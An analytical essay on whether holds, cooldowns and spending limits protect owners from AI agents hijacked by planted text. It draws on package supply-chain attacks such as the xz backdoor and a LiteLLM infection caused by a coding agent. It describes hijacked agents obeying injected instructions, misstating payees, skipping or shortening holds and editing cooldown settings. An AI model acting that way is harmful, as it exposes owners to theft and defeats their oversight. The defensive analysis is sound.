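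A hijacked agent may be harder to notice than an ordinary intruder, because it uses its own login and is supposed to be active. *Zombie Agents* found that an agent under an outsider's influence could still appear useful on normal tasks. An owner who judges the agent by its everyday work might then see nothing wrong for weeks.

The owner's inattention is the limit most like a robber's risk of arrest, because the attacker can't be sure when it will end. A hijacker may know how long a token lasts and can check whether his page is still online, but he usually can't tell whether the owner reads alerts every hour or once a week. That uncertainty might make some attackers impatient, but the memory experiments used simulated attackers, so they are not evidence of how a person would react.

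### Can the attacker respond during a wait?

A wait affects a hijacker differently depending on whether he can send the agent new instructions. An attacker who has planted a text and left can't. He must have anticipated any question the owner asks the agent, such as why it wants to pay a new supplier, and he can't ask for a smaller payment if the system rejects the first one as too large. The simulated attacker in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments couldn't send new instructions once the assistant had read the document.

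Such an attacker gains nothing useful from the delay, and it doesn't threaten him much either. But it gives the owner time to investigate while the attacker's plan stays the same. This advantage is smaller if the same text has hijacked many other agents, since some of their owners won't investigate.

An attacker who still has a connection could use the delay to answer the owner's questions through the agent, split a payment into smaller ones or look for another route to the money. If the agent regularly checks a web page or inbox that he can write to, he can change his instructions there without breaking into the owner's systems, although he has to wait for the agent to check again.

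An attacker who stays connected can benefit from extra time. In Sophos' phishing case, the attacker stole several employees' logins, then created email rules that moved certain messages into a rarely opened folder to help hide his activity. Nearly a week later, he used another employee's account to send more phishing emails to the same company. An attacker with similar access to an agent owner's inbox could hide the message warning the owner about a held payment, and a longer hold would give the attacker more time to do it.

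## What can a delay do against an attacker who can afford to wait?

A delay can stop a patient attacker only if someone notices the pending action and cancels it before the delay ends. The nearest tested case is in software, where many developers now make their tools wait a few days before installing newly published code. This wait would have kept out most known malicious releases, but not the best-hidden one. A limit on what an agent can spend or do is more dependable, because it reduces the loss even if nobody notices the attack.

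### How much does a hold let through?

Suppose an AI agent requests a payment and the owner's system holds it for T hours. If someone notices and cancels bad payments at a constant rate of r per hour, the share that survives the hold is:

S = e^(−rT)

| Rate of noticing (r) | 1-hour hold | 24-hour hold | 7-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 per hour | 99% | 79% | 19% |
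| 0.1 per hour | 90% | 9% | Less than 0.1% |

If nobody is looking, no hold helps, however long it is. A rate of 0.01 is close to what Sophos' three-day median implies.

The protection depends only on the product of r, the rate at which bad payments are noticed, and T, the length of the hold, so doubling r helps as much as doubling T. Noticing bad payments faster also doesn't inconvenience honest users, whereas a longer hold delays every payment.

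People don't watch at a constant rate, though. If an owner reviews requests at 9 each morning, an eight-hour hold on a payment requested at 11 p.m. ends at 7 a.m., before she looks. Some bad payments are also much harder to spot than others. Suppose people notice half of them at a rate of 0.2 per hour and never notice the rest because they look ordinary. The average rate is still 0.1, but a 24-hour hold now lets through about half of the bad payments instead of 9%, and a month-long hold does no better.

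The attacker's expected gain from one attempt is:

S × V − (1 − S) × L − c

V is what the attacker gets if the payment goes through, L is what he loses if someone catches it, and c is what the attempt costs him. For a robber, L includes prison and is about €285,000 on the Italian estimate. With a 9% chance of getting away, he would need a haul of almost €2.9 million to make the robbery worthwhile. An attacker whose hijack fails may lose only what he spent on the attempt, so L is close to zero. At the same 9% chance, a €10,000 payment would then be worth trying for if the attempt cost less than about €900.

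He can also try again. A thousand independent attempts against a 24-hour hold, with r at 0.1, would yield about 90 successes.

A delay is much more effective if one detection protects everyone. Suppose a thousand payments are pending and each owner notices at a rate of 0.001 per hour. A single payment would go unnoticed through a 24-hour hold 98% of the time. But if the first owner to notice can get all thousand cancelled, the combined rate is one per hour, and the chance that nobody notices within 24 hours is less than one in a billion. This assumes that the owners notice independently and that a warning reaches everyone immediately.

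### Waiting periods for new software

Users of software packages have something close to this shared protection. A package is code that other programs reuse. Developers publish packages to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and a program called a package manager downloads them. An attacker who steals a developer's credentials can publish a malicious new version, which automated tools may install within minutes. When somebody reports the malicious version, the registry can remove it for everyone.

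A waiting period, which developers call a cooldown, makes the package manager ignore versions younger than a set age. William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 after examining ten prominent attacks. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of them were caught in less than a week. Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) reports Woodruff's estimate that a wait would reduce exposure by 80–90%. Ten well-known cases are too few to support such a narrow range.

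*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives better figures. It reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them (88%), and a seven-day wait 40 (98%). The removal time of the remaining version is unknown. A one-day wait would have completely stopped ten of the 12 attacks.

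Most of the benefit therefore comes on the first day, but the later days still matter. A median of 3.1 hours implies an r of about 0.22. At that constant rate, fewer than one of the 41 versions should have lasted a day, but as many as five did. Some attacks were harder to find, as in the example of the ordinary-looking payments.

These percentages are probably too favourable, because the sample contains only attacks that somebody caught. A malicious version that nobody has found yet has outlasted every waiting period. Santos-Grueiro also excluded attacks that took over a project's own publishing system, and these may be harder to notice.

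#### Who uses them?

Package managers adopted waiting periods quickly. Nesbitt lists pnpm and Yarn in September 2025, Bun in October, uv in December, pip in January 2026 and npm in February. Ruby's Bundler followed in June, while Rust's Cargo still had only an experimental version in August. The updating tool Renovate had offered a wait since 2019, but that wait was meant to avoid unstable releases.

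Developers were slower to turn the feature on. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating tool. By April 30, 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the option, only 135 of them (9%) had set a wait, usually of seven days. Of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason, 43 had acted on a warning from an automated checker. None of the 135 later dropped the feature altogether, so the main obstacle seems to have been getting developers to turn it on.

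Some tools have since made waiting the default. pnpm introduced a one-day default in version 11, and Dependabot adopted a three-day default in July 2026, according to Willison's weblog. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that three days outlasts most known attacks without delaying updates more than necessary. Its main example is the September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were online for about two hours.

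### If everybody waits, who finds the attack?

In April 2026, Cal Paterson objected in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns depend on other people getting hacked first, because those who install immediately act as unpaid testers for those who wait. If everybody waited a week, he argued, everybody would discover the attack a week later.

In the model's terms, part of r comes from scanners and researchers who examine a new version without relying on it, and the rest comes from users who install it and notice something wrong. If everybody waits, users contribute nothing to r during the wait, and whether the wait still works depends on how good the scanners are.

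Woodruff replies that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware quickly, and that some people will always install new versions at once. In carlana's Lobste.rs thread on Paterson's essay, he added that scanners had caught the recent attacks on the packages Trivy and LiteLLM without anyone needing to fall victim first. The median of 3.1 hours makes his reply plausible, because automated scanning can easily work that fast, though the figure doesn't show who found each attack.

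#### The xz backdoor

The backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, fits Paterson's objection better. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates the attacker's first involvement to October 29, 2021. In 2022 he gained permission to change the code, and in 2023 he did most of the maintenance. On February 24, 2024, the project released version 5.6.0 with a hidden backdoor that could let him into affected servers without a valid login.

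Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found it on March 28, 33 days later. A seven-day wait would have ended 26 days too early, and even the 21-day wait that the security company Snyk applies to its automatic upgrades would have ended 12 days too early. An attacker who had spent more than two years gaining a project's trust would probably have been willing to wait another three weeks.

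In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund describes finding the backdoor after noticing that logins on a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution, were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had not been scanning for malware. The attacker had disguised most of the malicious code as test data, and part of what activated it was in the release download but not in the public source code.

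But a longer delay did help. Freund wrote that few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions, most of them only in pre-releases. Debian moves new software from its development version to a testing version after two to ten days, and prepares its stable version separately. Most users were protected because that process took more than a month and people like Freund were already using the software. If everyone had waited, he would not have seen the slow logins that led him to investigate.

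The attacker may also have had a deadline. Przymus and Durieux connect his burst of coding in early 2024 to a Red Hat release planned for the end of April. An attacker who can wait for years may still be in a hurry at the end, but a delay of a few days would have been too short to exploit that.

Better scanners could change the outcome. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI models could detect the xz backdoor by comparing the compiled library with an earlier version. GPT-5 identified the new version as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini did so only when it used GPT-5's summaries instead of its own. The test looked back at one famous case, which the models may have read about in training. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can also run them on his code before he publishes it.

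### What a hold on an agent's actions needs

The owner has to learn of a pending action through a channel the agent cannot control, which rules out an inbox it manages. The 2026 attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript package, shows a similar weakness. The attacker had changed the email address on the maintainer's account, so a warning sent to that address would have gone to the attacker. The notice to the owner should also take the payee and amount from the payment system, because a hijacked agent might misstate them.

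Somebody or something then has to check the action, which is sometimes easy. As an alternative to cooldowns, Paterson proposed that registries hold each new version before distributing it and notify the package's maintainers. A maintainer who hadn't published anything would know at once that something was wrong, without examining any code. This would not have stopped the xz attacker, who was a maintainer. An agent's owner may similarly notice a payment she never asked for. That is harder if she lets the agent choose its own suppliers, because she will then expect to see unfamiliar names.

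Software can check actions while the owner sleeps, and different checks can catch different attacks. pnpm has an optional rule that rejects a version with weaker proof of origin than earlier versions of the same package had. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this rule would have flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious versions, but those included all five that a one-day wait might have missed. But attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding the missing proof. If the checker is another AI system, it should see the requested action and the owner's original instructions rather than everything the agent read, because the text that hijacked the agent could also hijack the checker.

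The owner also needs the power to cancel, and the action must not change after she has checked it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated the danger of such a change in January 2026. A skill, a package of instructions and scripts for an agent, can include a script that downloads the current version of another package. That package can be harmless, or not exist at all, when someone reviews the skill. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, which the script downloads the next time it runs. Fixing the exact version of the package would help, but waiting longer before installing the skill would not, because there is nothing malicious to find yet.

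A held payment goes through if nobody responds, while a payment that needs approval does not. An approval rule therefore protects an owner who is asleep or on holiday, but it also stops her legitimate payments until she responds. It gives little protection if she approves every request without reading it.

Finally, the agent must not be able to shorten or skip the hold. An attacker gains nothing by planting instructions for an agent that cannot release the payment, just as a robber gains nothing by threatening a clerk who cannot open the safe. If the agent can change the hold, the attacker only has to include that step in his instructions.

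#### Do current tools meet these requirements?

Coding agents already install packages, so the waiting periods in package managers also delay their installs. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that decided to update the packages in an experimental project. One was LiteLLM, and the update downloaded and ran the malware. Someone discovered the infection from an unusual system load, not through the company's monitoring. A strict one-day wait would have blocked every malicious LiteLLM version in the reconstructed attacks, if the agent had not changed the setting.

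The table draws on Nesbitt and, for pnpm's default, on Santos-Grueiro.

| Tool | Wait in 2026 | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11 and later | 1 day by default | Newer version allowed if no older one fits; list of exempt packages |
| Dependabot | 3 days by default | Security updates skip it; projects can change the length |
| Bundler | Optional | Setting the wait to zero in the install command |
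| VS Code extensions | 2 hours by default | Manual updates, new installations and trusted publishers |
| gem.coop, a Ruby package server | 48 hours at a special address | Using a different address |

These exceptions make sense for a developer who has chosen to wait and may need to change his mind. They are a problem if a hijacked agent can edit the project's settings or choose the installation command. pnpm's default becomes strict if someone sets the wait explicitly, but that setting can be in a project file that a coding agent can often edit.

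A company can deal with this by enforcing the wait somewhere the agent can't access, such as a company server that all packages must come through. Payment holds should likewise be enforced by the bank, which can hold a payment whatever the agent does, because a hold in the agent's own software is only as trustworthy as the agent. The bank would also have to warn the owner directly and accept a cancellation only from her.

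### What does it cost to hold legitimate actions?

Most held actions are legitimate, so even a short wait can be expensive overall. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and the average fraud costs $5,000. The expected loss is 50 cents a payment, and a 24-hour hold that prevents 90% of it would save 45 cents. If a day's delay costs the average business more than that per payment, holding every payment makes it worse off. If one payment in 100 to a new payee is fraudulent, the same hold on those payments would save $45 each. Holding payments to new payees, or actions that nobody can undo, therefore makes more sense than holding everything.

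Checking takes time as well. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the owner spends 100 minutes a day on them. If one request in 10,000 is bad, she would see a bad one about every 50 days. Few people would still be reading carefully by then, so adding more requests to the queue may lower r for every request.

A hold on new package versions can also delay security fixes, giving attackers more time to exploit the flaws. Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes a 24-hour wait that held up an urgent fix until his team exempted the package. Dependabot avoids this problem by letting security updates through immediately.

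If urgent actions are exempt from a delay, an attacker can try to make his own action look urgent. Commenters on Brockmeier's article pointed out that if a maintainer can mark a release as urgent, so can someone who has stolen his account. Hex, the package manager for the programming language Elixir, handles this better by dropping the wait when there is a published warning about the version already in use, or when that version has been withdrawn. The publisher of the new version can't skip the wait just by calling it urgent. Likewise, an agent shouldn't be able to release a payment just by claiming it is urgent.

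### Limiting what the agent can reach

A spending limit carries over from shops to AI agents better than a delay does, because it doesn't depend on the attacker being in a hurry. If a hijacked agent has access to a $50,000 account and the hijacker tries to take as much as possible in one payment, the limit caps that payment however long the hijacker is willing to wait.

| Protection | Average loss if someone notices at 0.1 per hour | Loss if nobody notices |
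|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 24-hour hold | $4,500 | $50,000 |
| $2,000 total limit | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | $180 | $2,000 |

To stop a patient attacker, a limit has to apply to the total amount withdrawn. Under a daily limit of $500, he can empty a $50,000 account in 100 days. If discovery takes a median of 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases, he has a 57% chance of finishing. A total limit of $2,000 that only the owner can renew stops him after $2,000, although it looks less strict than the daily limit. Renewing it also gives her an occasion to check where the money went, but if she renews it automatically, she has in effect set a periodic limit.

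Attackers can also split one large action into many small ones. If the bank delays only payments over $1,000, the hijacker can take nearly all the money in 50 payments of $999. Splitting does give the owner more chances to notice. If she has an independent 5% chance of spotting each payment, she will probably spot at least one by the 14th, but by then she may have lost about $14,000. The threshold should therefore apply to the running total across all new payees, since an attacker may control several accounts.

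The low limit may not deter the attacker. A robber who finds only £300 in a till must decide whether that is worth the risk of prison. Someone who has hijacked a thousand agents with the same text can take $500 from each and collect $500,000. Each owner loses little and may not bother to report it. A payment company that sees all thousand payments going to the same few accounts is more likely to notice, and can then protect the other owners.

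Spending limits don't prevent harm that isn't financial. A hijacked agent can leak a password in one short message, so limiting the number of messages doesn't prevent that either. The owner has to limit the agent's permissions instead, for example by keeping the password out of its reach or letting it write only to known addresses. An agent without permission to delete records can't delete them for a hijacker, however long he waits. New York's bus drivers were protected in much the same way once they stopped carrying change.

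Restricting the agent also limits what it can do for its owner. Santos-Grueiro tested a comparable restriction on packages, under which a registry would accept new versions only from a project's own automated publishing system. It would have blocked all 17 malicious versions of packages that had used such a system before. But it would also have blocked 31 of 34 other versions that pnpm's rule rejects, including security fixes that maintainers had published by hand.

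Restricting who may act also fails if the attacker controls someone who has permission. In a wider survey of malicious npm packages, Santos-Grueiro found 119 versions that attackers had published through the projects' own systems. Similarly, a rule that only a certain AI agent may make payments would not stop an attacker who hijacked that agent. Limiting the agent to a few known payees would stop him from sending the money to himself.
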